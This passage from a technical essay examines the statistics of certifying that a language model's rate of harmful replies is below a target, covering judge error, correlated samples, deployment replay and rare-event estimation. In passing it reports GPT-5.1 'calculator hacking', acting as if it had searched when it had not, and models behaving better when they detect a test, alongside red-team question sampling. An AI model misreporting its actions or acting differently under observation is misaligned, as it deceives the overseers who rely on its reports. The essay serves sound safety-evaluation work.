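Examples from another model can also mislead, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with right and wrong exam answers. Fiedler measures judges by J, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.18 when judging one model's biology answers and 0.53 when judging another's, and a second judge showed a similar gap. On mathematics, Gemma 4 31B's two scores were close, at 0.64 and 0.67, so a judge that is consistent across models in one subject may not be in another.

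If the examples are easier for the judge to catch than real harm, the certificate's guarantee fails, and nothing in the data shows it. Suppose the judge catches nearly all the examples but only 40% of the harmful conversations in real traffic. A model whose rate of harmful replies is just above the target then passes the test of 46,100 conversations about 16% of the time, instead of at most 2.5%. If the judge catches only 20%, the model passes about 40% of the time.

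Checking directly for missed harm takes a lot of human review. If the judge's sensitivity is 80% and the rate of harmful conversations is at the target, the judge misses one harmful conversation in every 50,000 conversations. To show with 97.5% confidence that missed harm is no more common than that, people would have to read about 184,000 unflagged conversations and find no harmful ones.

A less demanding precaution is to test the judge on each kind of harm separately. If it catches at least 80% of every kind, its overall sensitivity is at least 80% whatever the mix in real traffic. With ten kinds, this takes 17 examples of each, or 170 in total. The error probability doesn't need to be divided further among the kinds, just as it doesn't when Learn then Test limits two rates at once. But like tests on synthetic examples, these tests don't measure how well the judge catches kinds of harm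 that are not on the list.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Instead of having people review the flags, a developer could subtract the expected false alarms. Solving the flagged-rate equation for p gives

p = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is and gave the adjustment. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails if s equals f, because the judge then flags harmful and harmless conversations at the same rate.

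The correction works well when harm is common compared with false alarms. In the running example, it subtracts 30 expected false alarms from about 32 flags, leaving about 2 harmful conversations. The number of flags has a standard deviation of about 5.7 across samples. A sample with 38 flags gives an estimated harm rate of 0.00033, and one with 27 gives −0.00013. For a model exactly at the target, the estimate is negative in about three samples out of ten.

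Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) complain in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the correction often gives negative estimates, and that it treats the test's error rates as known when they are only estimates. In its online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, Ausvet describes an estimate below zero as inconsistent with the assumed error rates. That interpretation is too strict for rare harm, because chance alone often makes the estimate negative even when the assumed rates are exactly right.

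Small calibration samples make this worse. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the judge had a specificity of 91/94, so the correction is valid only when the judge flags at least 3.2% of cases. Below that, the estimate is set to zero. A harm judge with the same error rates would flag about 3.2% of conversations at the target rate. Nearly half of all samples would then give an estimate of exactly zero, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding of no harm.

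Larger samples help, but even with s and f known exactly, the developer needs about 1.8 million judged conversations to bring the 95% margin down to half the target. In practice, f is also an estimate. If the developer estimates f as 0.0011 when it is really 0.001, the corrected rate is too low by about 0.000125, which is more than the target itself.

### Studies of inference with model judges

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 adapt these ideas to language-model judges and give confidence intervals that allow for errors in s and f. Their simulations cover much higher rates than one in ten thousand:

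| Study | Rates simulated | Human labels | Judge labels | Lowest rate above zero, relative to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 | 200 | 1,000 | 500 times |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.1 to 0.9 | about 20, 100 or 200 | the rest of 2,000 | 1,000 times |
| Feng and colleagues | 0.01 to 0.50 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 times |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines the Rogan-Gladen correction with an interval that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count. A judge that catches 17 out of 17 harmful replies therefore gets an estimated sensitivity of 18/19, with some uncertainty, instead of 100% with no uncertainty. In 10,000 simulated runs at each rate, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. On real votes about which of two chatbots gave the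 better reply, coverage was between 95% and 99%, and the intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide. These intervals are narrow enough to rank chatbots, but even the narrowest is about 1,800 times as wide as the target.

Their method still works when harm is more common in the calibration examples than in the test conversations, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates in both. The bound on confirmed harm also assumes that the judge's sensitivity is the same in both, and Fiedler's results show that this assumption can fail.

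*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan-Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average label and subtracts the judge's average error, measured on a random subset that people have labelled. On real preference votes, with true shares near one half, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, while those from the best alternatives were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. The random subset is a problem when harm is rare. If people label 3,000 conversations from a model whose harm rate is at the target, there is a 74% chance that none is harmful, in which case the labels give no information about how often the judge misses harm.

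*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to a certificate. It tests whether a model's failure rate is below a limit α by converting α into a limit on the flagged rate, f + (s − f)α, where s and f are the shares of harmful and harmless replies that the judge flags. It then lowers that limit by a margin for uncertainty in the estimates of s, f and the flagged rate. The main simulation set α to 0.25 and repeated each setting 1,000 times, and further tests used three real datasets with limits from 0.01 to 0.99. The share of bad models that passed stayed within the 5% allowed.

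One of the paper's examples shows how a single calibration sample can still give the wrong result. A classifier of hateful tweets had an error rate of 41%, well above the limit of 30%. Based on 25 human labels, the judge was estimated to wrongly flag 53% of correct answers. If that estimate were right, the judge would be expected to flag 67% of answers from a classifier exactly at the limit. It had flagged only 45%, so the classifier passed. Overestimating this rate, f, makes a bad model look good because the correction counts real failures as the judge's mistakes.

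Feng and colleagues claim in their abstract to control this error in finite samples. But their theorem limits the error to 5% plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the sample sizes, and the proof relies on normal approximations. They acknowledge that these approximations may be less accurate for rare failures, and suggest using Clopper-Pearson bounds instead.

The amount of human labelling required is a bigger obstacle at the running target. The limit on the flagged rate is only about 0.00008 above the false-positive rate of 0.001, so the margin has to be smaller than that. Even with unlimited judge labels and a known sensitivity, a model that never does harm would need about 420,000 human-labelled harmless conversations to have an even chance of passing. Reviewing the flags avoids this because the developer never has to estimate f. Fiedler recommends checking that J is high before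 trusting a corrected estimate, but the judge here has a J of 0.80 and the correction is still impractical. Whether the correction is practical depends on how f compares with p, and J doesn't depend on p.

### When careful reviewers disagree

All of this assumes that each conversation has a correct label. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the reply lists them along with the gases they produce. One reviewer sees safety advice, and another sees instructions for poisoning someone. Both have read the conversation carefully, and rereading it won't resolve their disagreement.

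Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or that a protocol fixed in advance resolves their disagreements. Feng and colleagues leave the problem to future work, and suggest treating the true label as a hidden variable that reviewers observe with noise. That approach suits mistakes made by tired or careless reviewers, but not disagreements between people who apply different standards, since there is then no true label for them to be wrong about.

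The certificate therefore has to name a written policy, and p is the rate of conversations that are harmful under that policy. For example, Feng and colleagues gave one of their judges instructions that list 19 categories, including human trafficking but also insults and copyright issues. Under these instructions, a reply is unsafe only if it actively provides, encourages or justifies something in those categories, and neutral descriptions of risks are safe. The reply about cleaning products would probably pass. Under a stricter policy it would count as harmful, and the same model would have a higher p.

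The policy also has to state how to combine reviewers' judgments. Suppose two people read all 77,500 conversations in the earlier plan, which allows at most three harmful ones. They agree that two are harmful and disagree about three more. If a conversation counts as harmful only when both reviewers call it harmful, the count is two, the upper bound is 0.000081, and the model passes. If one reviewer's judgment is enough, the count is five, the bound is 0.000136, and the model fails. The developer has to fix this rule in advance too, and publishing both bounds lets readers see how much the result depends on it.

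The harmful examples for testing the judge need the same rule. Keeping only the clear cases, on which everyone agrees, would overstate the judge's sensitivity, because these are also the easiest for it. Suppose one vote is enough to label a conversation harmful, 60% of harmful conversations are clear and 40% are disputed, and the judge catches 95% of the clear ones and half of the disputed ones. Its sensitivity is 77%, but a test on clear cases alone would suggest 95%. Reviewers should also label the examples without seeing the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict on its labelling form and acknowledges that this pulls people's labels towards the judge's. If a reviewer sees "harmless" on a harmful example and goes along with it, the sensitivity test doesn't count the judge's miss.

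## When the sampled conversations differ from the deployed ones

The sample sizes so far assume that the developer draws conversations independently from the distribution D named in the certificate. But harmful replies tend to cluster in the same conversations and with the same users. Before launch, the developer also has no conversations between real users and the new model, so it has to sample from something else.

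### Replies that fail together

Suppose a developer judges ten replies from each of 3,000 conversations and finds no harm in any of the 30,000. If the replies were independent, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.0001 on the rate per reply. But if the replies in a conversation are always either all harmful or all harmless, nine of every ten labels add no information. The sample is then equivalent to 3,000 independent draws, and the bound is 0.001.

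*The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) explains why replies in the same conversation depend on one another. The model writes each reply in response to the whole conversation so far, and the user's next message responds to that reply. Counting such replies as independent evidence is a mistake called pseudoreplication.

*TAF-MED* (2026) shows how strong the effect can be. It reports on 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. If these failures had been independent, about 87% of conversations would have contained at least one. The actual figure was 71.6%, because the unsafe replies were concentrated in the same conversations. Some of this concentration comes from pooling models that differ greatly in safety.

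Most real samples lie between full independence and failing together. Statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect,

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ,

where m is the number of replies per conversation and ρ is the correlation between their labels. The effective sample size is the number of replies divided by the design effect. For the 30,000 clean replies, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound per reply |
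|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30,000 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 15,800 | 0.00019 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5,500 | 0.00055 |
| 1 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.001 |

The last column is approximate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against putting an effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each conversation has its own harm rate drawn from a beta distribution. With ρ = 0.1, that model gives a bound of about 0.00014 for this sample, so the approximation is conservative here.

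Neither calculation helps a developer who doesn't know ρ, and the developer can't estimate ρ from a clean sample, because it has no harmful replies to show whether harm clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which are calculated from how far the scores in each group deviate together from the overall average. In a clean sample every deviation is zero, so the standard error is zero. It is safer to judge each conversation as a whole and count it once, as the certificate does.

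Developers' own reports sometimes mix the two units. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an older model from Anthropic, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled and scored five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

### Many conversations from a few people

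The same formula applies when a user contributes more than one conversation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for texts written by the same person, following Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. In the earlier example of 100 conversations from each of 300 users, a correlation of only 0.01 cuts the effective sample size from 30,000 to about 15,100, and a correlation of 0.1 cuts it to about 2,800.

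Sampling more conversations from the same people soon adds little information. If the correlation between one person's conversations is ρ, then any number of them are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, or ten when ρ is 0.1. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) makes the same point about a model's repeated ratings of the same item. In one of its experiments, ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, so running a judge ten times on each conversation also adds little.

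In a trial with 300 invited users, the developer could judge every conversation and know exactly how often those users received harmful replies. But even if none of them did, the developer could not rule out that 1% of the public would use the system in ways that lead to harmful replies.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which it announced in June 2026, starts from what users wrote to an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

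1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations, keep everything up to each message, and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Graders, which are copies of GPT-5 Thinking with fixed instructions, label the new reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share they flag is the forecast.
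5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the results with the forecasts.

The study tracked eleven categories of disallowed content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine of other misbehaviour, such as making up facts. It used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, traffic from other companies' programs, and conversations with attached files. Anyone issuing a certificate based on this sample would have to specify that narrower distribution.

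Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate measured after release. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by at least that factor. OpenAI's older test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

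OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning the team recorded them publicly in advance. The paper specifies that the team registered forecasts before the March release, improved the method afterward, and registered new forecasts in April before anyone had looked at the outcomes.

### Turning the measured rates into bounds

The sample for GPT-5.4 after release is large enough to compare its rates with the running target. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds in the table assume a sample of 700,000 replies, one from each conversation.

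| Category | Flagged per 100,000 replies | Approximate count | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 26 | 0.000052 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 32 | 0.000061 |
| Mental health | 5.2 | 36 | 0.000068 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 80 | 0.00014 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 96 | 0.00016 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 771 | 0.0012 |

The bound for self-harm is about half the target. It would still be below the target if the rate came from only 100,000 replies, since four cases in 100,000 give a bound of 0.000092. Violence is above the target, and this is unlikely to be chance because its 95% lower bound, about 0.000115, is also above it.

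A developer who checked all eleven content categories and then announced the ones that passed would need to correct for multiple tests. Making this correction by dividing the 5% by eleven raises the self-harm bound only to about 0.00006. The definition of harm matters much more. If a reply counts as harmful when it falls into any of the eleven categories, the combined rate is between 110 and 312 per 100,000, or 11 to 31 times the target, depending on how much the categories overlap.

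These rates are per reply, so in conversations with ten replies, the self-harm bound allows a rate of up to about 0.0005 per conversation. They also measure how often a model grader flags a reply, and the grader makes the errors described in the previous section.

### Misbehaviour that nobody has listed

Graders count only the kinds of misbehaviour they are told to look for. To account for other kinds, Williams and colleagues calculated in advance how common a new one would have to be for an audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic to find it reliably. The threshold was 0.00286% of replies, or about one in 35,000.

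They assumed that the audit detects any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. In 700,000 replies, a kind at the threshold rate would occur 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times with a probability of 0.5%. They also assumed that there are at most ten new kinds, so the chance that the audit misses at least one kind above that rate is at most 5%.

The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. How much this shows depends on whether the audit recognised every occurrence. If it recognised only half, the threshold would double. The evidence for its recall is a single case, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for the answer. A replay would have exposed this before release, but the behaviour was fairly common, and Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited.

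The threshold also applies to each kind separately, so ten new kinds, each just below it, could total almost 0.0286% of replies, nearly three times the running target.

### A forecast 21 times too low

Calculator hacking also produced the method's worst forecast. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the graders found 35.2 after release.

The study included roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, so a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases. That gives a 95% upper bound of 3.9 per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35 per 100,000, nine times the bound. Clopper-Pearson accounts only for sampling error in drawing from the replayed conversations, so a larger sample would have made this worse by moving the bound closer to the wrong rate.

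Williams and colleagues separate two reasons why a replay can give misleading results, which are replay error and changed traffic. To measure replay error, they had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again. Because the traffic is the same, any systematic difference from the real replies must come from the replay. To measure the effect of changed traffic, they compared GPT-5.4's replayed answers on two sets of messages, those written for GPT-5.2 and those written for GPT-5.4.

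Replay error caused most of the largest misses. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the replay error came mainly from software that generated the replayed replies differently from the live service. They have since corrected that software.

Tool calls are harder to replay because the same web search or command may now return a different result. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team had another model simulate the tools. GPT-5.4 then judged which session in each pair was real and which was simulated. At first it picked the simulated session as real in 11.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. This rose to 49.5% once the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services.

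Traffic also changed while a single model was in use. The typical week-to-week variation in a category was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although OpenAI was updating system prompts during the same weeks. This is a reason to replay the most recent conversations available.

An error that is small for a forecast, such as a factor of 2.5, is large for a certificate. To allow for it, the developer would have to show that the replayed rate is at most 0.00004, which requires about 74,900 conversations with no harmful reply. Allowing for an error as large as the one for calculator hacking would require about 629,000 such conversations. These are the worst errors seen in only a few releases, so the next one could be larger.

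A replay also stops after one reply. In *TAF-MED*, 2,915 conversations began with a safe reply, and 61.4% of those later turned unsafe. A replay can start from a late point in a conversation, but the old model wrote the earlier replies. If the old model refused a request that the new one would have granted, the recorded conversation continues from the refusal. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement. That is reassuring about common misbehaviour in ordinary traffic, but it is weaker evidence about rare harm that builds up over many turns.

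### Public conversations and recognisable tests

Evaluators outside a company usually can't replay its private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations.

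*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 or less. For six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains little work of this kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a single greeting.

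These forecasts are useful for comparing models, but they are weak support for a certificate. To allow for a forecast 11 times too low, an evaluator would need about 330,000 conversations without a harmful reply, more than three times as many as the study replayed for each model. One forecast in 20 was off by more than a factor of 11.

Models rarely recognise replayed conversations as tests, which gives these conversations an advantage over most written tests. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will have a lower rate of harm in the sample than in use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. Reasoning about oversight appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076%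 of replayed ones, and 0.84% to 76% of transcripts from conventional tests.

These results are evidence against private tests that use messages written by testers or another model, unless those messages are very realistic. But they don't prove that replays and real use are equivalent at the target rate, because two averages can match closely while the model behaves differently in one conversation in 10,000.

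### Distributions written by the evaluator

Instead of using recorded traffic, an evaluator can invent a distribution of conversations and certify the model for that distribution. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) do this in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* with a framework called C3LLM. They took 68 harmful goals, such as making a toxin, and had language models write 100 related questions for each that were less obviously harmful. They then linked questions with similar meanings in a graph, so that a path through the graph resembles a conversation.

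They defined four ways to draw a sequence of questions:

- at random, sometimes with text added to get around the model's training;
- along a path in the graph;
- along a path that ends close to the harmful goal;
- adaptively, tending to move closer to the goal after an answer and away from it after a refusal.

For each goal and each way of drawing questions, they sampled 50 sequences, had GPT-4o judge the replies, and computed a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval.

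A program makes the draws, so they are independent and anyone can repeat them. But with 50 draws, even a sample with no harmful replies gives an upper limit of 7.1%, about 700 times the running target. Amazon's Nova Premier had this limit on cybercrime, the best typical result in the study. Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to show that models are unsafe, and 50 draws can be enough for that. For example, DeepSeek-R1's typical interval on cybercrime, with random questions and added text, ran from 72% to 94%.

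The result also depends on how the evaluator defined the distribution. On the same cybercrime goals, the typical interval for Claude Sonnet 4 was 3% to 21% with random questions and 20% to 47% with paths that ended close to the goal. Neither interval measures how often the model helps with cybercrime in deployment, because nobody knows how often users follow such paths.

Kaur argues mathematically that a sample with no harmful replies from one distribution places no limit on the harm rate under another, unless something links the two, because a kind of conversation that is almost absent from the test could make up nearly all the real traffic. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of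 no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

### Users who adapt to the system

C3LLM's adaptive questioner follows a rule that its designers fixed beforehand, so its conversations still come from one distribution. Real users can change how they question the model. They give up on requests that it refuses, reuse wording that works, and post that wording for others to copy. The conversations that become common then depend on the weaknesses people discover in the new model. A developer can't sample from that distribution before launch because it doesn't exist yet.

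In the two-prompt service from the first section, Model 1 qualified only because prompt B, which it nearly always answered harmfully, came from one user in 100,000. If someone posts prompt B on a forum and one user in 1,000 tries it, the rate of harmful replies rises to 0.00099, about ten times the target, and the certificate no longer holds even though the model hasn't changed.

Developers hire testers who adapt in the same way, but Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run only one trial. If 30 independent experts each send 100 messages and none gets a harmful reply, the sample size is 30, not 3,000. The developer can then say with 95% confidence only that such an attempt would succeed at most about 9.5% of the time.

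*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies what failed single attempts imply about a long campaign. In one example, an AI agent must pass four steps to complete a dangerous task, and testers try each step ten times without a success. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the testers can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same guarantee holds for only ten attempts. A chatbot user who can edit a refused message and try again from the same point is closer to the second case.

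Even those figures assume that no history of earlier attempts makes a step easier than it was in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and note that the test doesn't check it. An attacker who learns from refusals violates it. Limiting each step's average success rate across attackers is not enough either. Suppose that 1% of attackers know a trick that works at every step, and nobody else ever succeeds. Each step then has an average success rate of 1%, but the chance of passing two steps is also 1%, not the 0.01% it would be if the steps were independent.

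### How much change a certificate can absorb

For slower changes in traffic, the developer can calculate how far the rate might rise. Divide conversations into types according to what users write. Let D(t) be the share of type t when the developer drew the sample, D′(t) its share later, and q(t) the probability that a conversation of that type contains harm. If no type becomes more than W times as common, and each q(t) stays the same, then the later rate is

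p′ = Σ D′(t) · q(t) ≤ W · Σ D(t) · q(t) = W · p.

The developer then needs W times as many clean conversations, or about 300,000 for W = 10. A cap on importance weights leads to the same increase, but here the change is in what users write instead of in what the model replies.

W is hard to choose. For prompt B, which went from one user in 100,000 to one in 1,000, W is 100. A developer can measure changes in the shares of broad types, such as questions about chemistry, but people may start asking more dangerous questions within a type, which raises q(t). Types narrow enough to prevent this are mostly too rare to measure.

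Some types will also be new, for instance after the service gains a tool or opens in another country. If a share ε of later conversations belongs to types that the sample could not contain, the bound becomes

p′ ≤ W · p + ε.

If one conversation in 10,000 is of a new type, these conversations alone could then account for every harmful reply the target allows, unless the developer has separate evidence about them. Larger changes can invalidate a guarantee completely. Kotte's thresholds, for example, exceeded their target in 14 of 16 runs on new datasets.

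After launch, the developer can draw a fresh random sample from the live service, and a certificate based on it needs no W for the period the sample covers. A service with a million conversations a day produces 29,956 conversations in about 43 minutes, though a sample spread over a week would represent its users better. By the time the judge has finished, the certificate describes last week's traffic, and applying it to next week's again requires a value for W. Frequent sampling keeps W small when traffic changes gradually, but a prompt that spreads overnight can change the traffic by more than W allows.

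## Methods that need fewer conversations

Judging 29,956 conversations is expensive, and imperfect judges and changing traffic raise the number needed. Researchers have developed methods for studying rare harm with smaller samples. Some reduce the number of replies the model has to generate, some the number of labels, and some the amount of traffic the developer has to collect. Most estimate a probability but do not provide the upper confidence bound that a certificate requires.

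### Two models that look the same

No method can greatly reduce the number of conversations needed without making assumptions about those outside the sample. Suppose Model A never gives harmful replies, and Model B behaves identically except on a share of traffic just above α, where its replies are always harmful. Unless the sample includes some of that traffic, both models produce the same data, and no analysis can tell them apart. A sample of 1,000 conversations misses that traffic about 90% of the time.

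A procedure that often certifies Model A will therefore often certify Model B too. Let c be the chance that A passes after n conversations. If the harmful share could lie anywhere in the traffic, then for at least one position Model B passes with probability at least c · (1 − α)^n. The certificate allows this to be at most δ, so

c ≤ δ / (1 − α)^n.

With 1,000 conversations, even a model that never gives a harmful reply can pass at most 5.5% of the time, and with 10,000 at most 14%. It can pass every time only with at least 29,956 conversations, the number used in the zero-failure test. Choosing the prompts instead of drawing them at random doesn't help a developer who has no idea which prompts lead to harmful replies.

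The argument applies only to methods that learn about a model from its replies. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but someone who knows how the model works can estimate how often that code appears without sampling its outputs, by assuming that the hash function behaves randomly.

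The methods below get around the limit by assuming something, by using information other than replies, or by making a different claim:

| Method | What it saves | What it relies on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling risky conversations more often | Labels | Outside evidence about ordinary conversations, for large savings | Upper bound |
| Sampling from an unsafe copy of the model | Replies and labels for each prompt | The copy often writes every kind of harmful reply that the original can | Estimate |
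| Extrapolating to more queries | Traffic | The riskiest queries follow a fitted curve | Estimate |
| Extrapolating from altered models | Replies and labels for each prompt | A straight line continues to the original model | Estimate |
| Searching the tree of possible replies | Replies | Access to token probabilities | Guaranteed lower bound for one prompt |
| Predicting the first unsafe reply | Replies to new prompts | New prompts come from the same distribution | Guarantee for most prompts |

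### Sampling risky conversations more often

Stratified sampling divides conversations into groups and samples each group separately. Suppose a program sorts conversations by the user's first message and classes 1% as risky and 99% as ordinary. The developer can measure these shares on a large unlabelled log, so we can treat them as known. The overall rate is

p = 0.01 × (rate among risky) + 0.99 × (rate among ordinary).

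Suppose 1% of conversations are risky, and the model does harm in one in 200 of those and never in ordinary ones. Its overall rate is then 0.00005, half the target. The developer judges 1,000 conversations from each group and finds five harmful ones, all in the risky group. The weighted estimate is 0.01 × 0.005 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.00005, which matches the true rate. A plain sample of 2,000 conversations would contain no harmful ones about 90% of the time.

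The upper bound is much less impressive. With an error probability of 2.5% for each group, a developer who finds no harmful replies in 1,000 ordinary conversations can conclude only that the rate among all ordinary conversations is below 0.0037. The bound on the overall rate is then about 0.0038, or 38 times the target, and nearly all of it comes from the ordinary conversations, where the developer found no harm.

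If the developer certifies only when neither sample contains a harmful reply, the test takes about 300 risky conversations and 29,660 ordinary ones. This is the same total as before, split in the same proportions as the traffic. With fewer ordinary conversations, a model whose harmful replies all fell in that group would pass too easily.

Stratification saves labels when most of the harm is in the risky group and the model isn't far below the target. A plain test needs about 255,000 conversations to give a model with half the target rate a 90% chance of passing. For the model in this example, a stratified test gives the same chance with 100,000 ordinary conversations and about 34,000 risky ones. But the ordinary group still accounts for three quarters of the labels, and the developer has to sort about 3.4 million conversations to find enough risky ones.

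Reducing the number of conversations further requires outside evidence. If the developer already knew that the rate of harmful replies in ordinary conversations was at most 0.00005, about 590 risky conversations with no harmful replies would be enough to complete the certificate. Nearly all of the reduction comes from that assumption. The sorting program's mistakes don't invalidate the calculation, because its output defines the groups, but each disguised risky request that it classes as ordinary makes the assumption less likely to be true.

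### Sampling from an unsafe copy of the model

Importance sampling deliberately produces rare events more often than they would normally occur, then corrects the estimate for this. Wu and Hilton tested it on three very small language models, estimating the probability that a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. They used tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model.

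Wu and Hilton's most accurate methods used importance sampling, which searched for inputs that made the chosen token more likely and gave those inputs less weight in the average. Another approach fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and extrapolated to the rare token. One version split each activation into two parts and assumed that the parts were independent, so that 65,536 samples yielded about 4.3 billion combinations. It did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A developer would not have those probabilities.

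*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same single-token problem by splitting a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if one input in ten reaches a first score level, and one in ten of those reaches the next, four such steps give a probability of 0.0001. A few hundred samples are enough to measure each step. The method works if inputs approach the rare output gradually, but it can miss an output that appears suddenly among low-scoring inputs.

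Angell and colleagues, in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, moved from single tokens to whole harmful replies. They fix a prompt and estimate q(x), the probability of a harmful reply to it, as follows:

1. They find a direction in the model's activations that is associated with refusing, and partly remove it. This creates an unsafe copy of the model.
2. They bring the copy closer to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities, or by letting the original take over after the first few tokens. They choose these settings on a tenth of the prompts.
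3. The copy writes replies, and a judge labels them.
4. Each harmful reply counts according to its importance weight, here its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

Suppose the original model answers a prompt harmfully with probability 0.0001 and the copy with probability 0.2, and every harmful reply has a weight of 0.0005. About 100 of 500 replies from the copy are harmful, so the estimate is about 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, with a random error of about 9%. If the original model wrote the 500 replies instead, there would be a 95% chance that none was harmful.

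In tests on the 313 harmful requests and five models from the first section, 1,000 replies from the copy generally gave estimates close to those from 10,000 replies by the original. Angell and colleagues estimate that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies overall, with about 500 enough for probabilities near 0.0001. However, the comparison leaves out requests for which none of the original's 10,000 replies was harmful, which was 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. Where only one or two of the 10,000 replies were harmful, the original's estimate is itself imprecise.

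The estimate is correct on average if the copy can write every reply that the original can, but it can still be too low in nearly every sample. Suppose the original's harmful probability is 0.0001, and half of it lies in replies that the copy writes only once in 100,000 attempts. In 99.5% of samples of 500, none of these replies appears and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true value. In the remaining samples, one such reply raises the estimate to about 0.01, which is 100 times too high.

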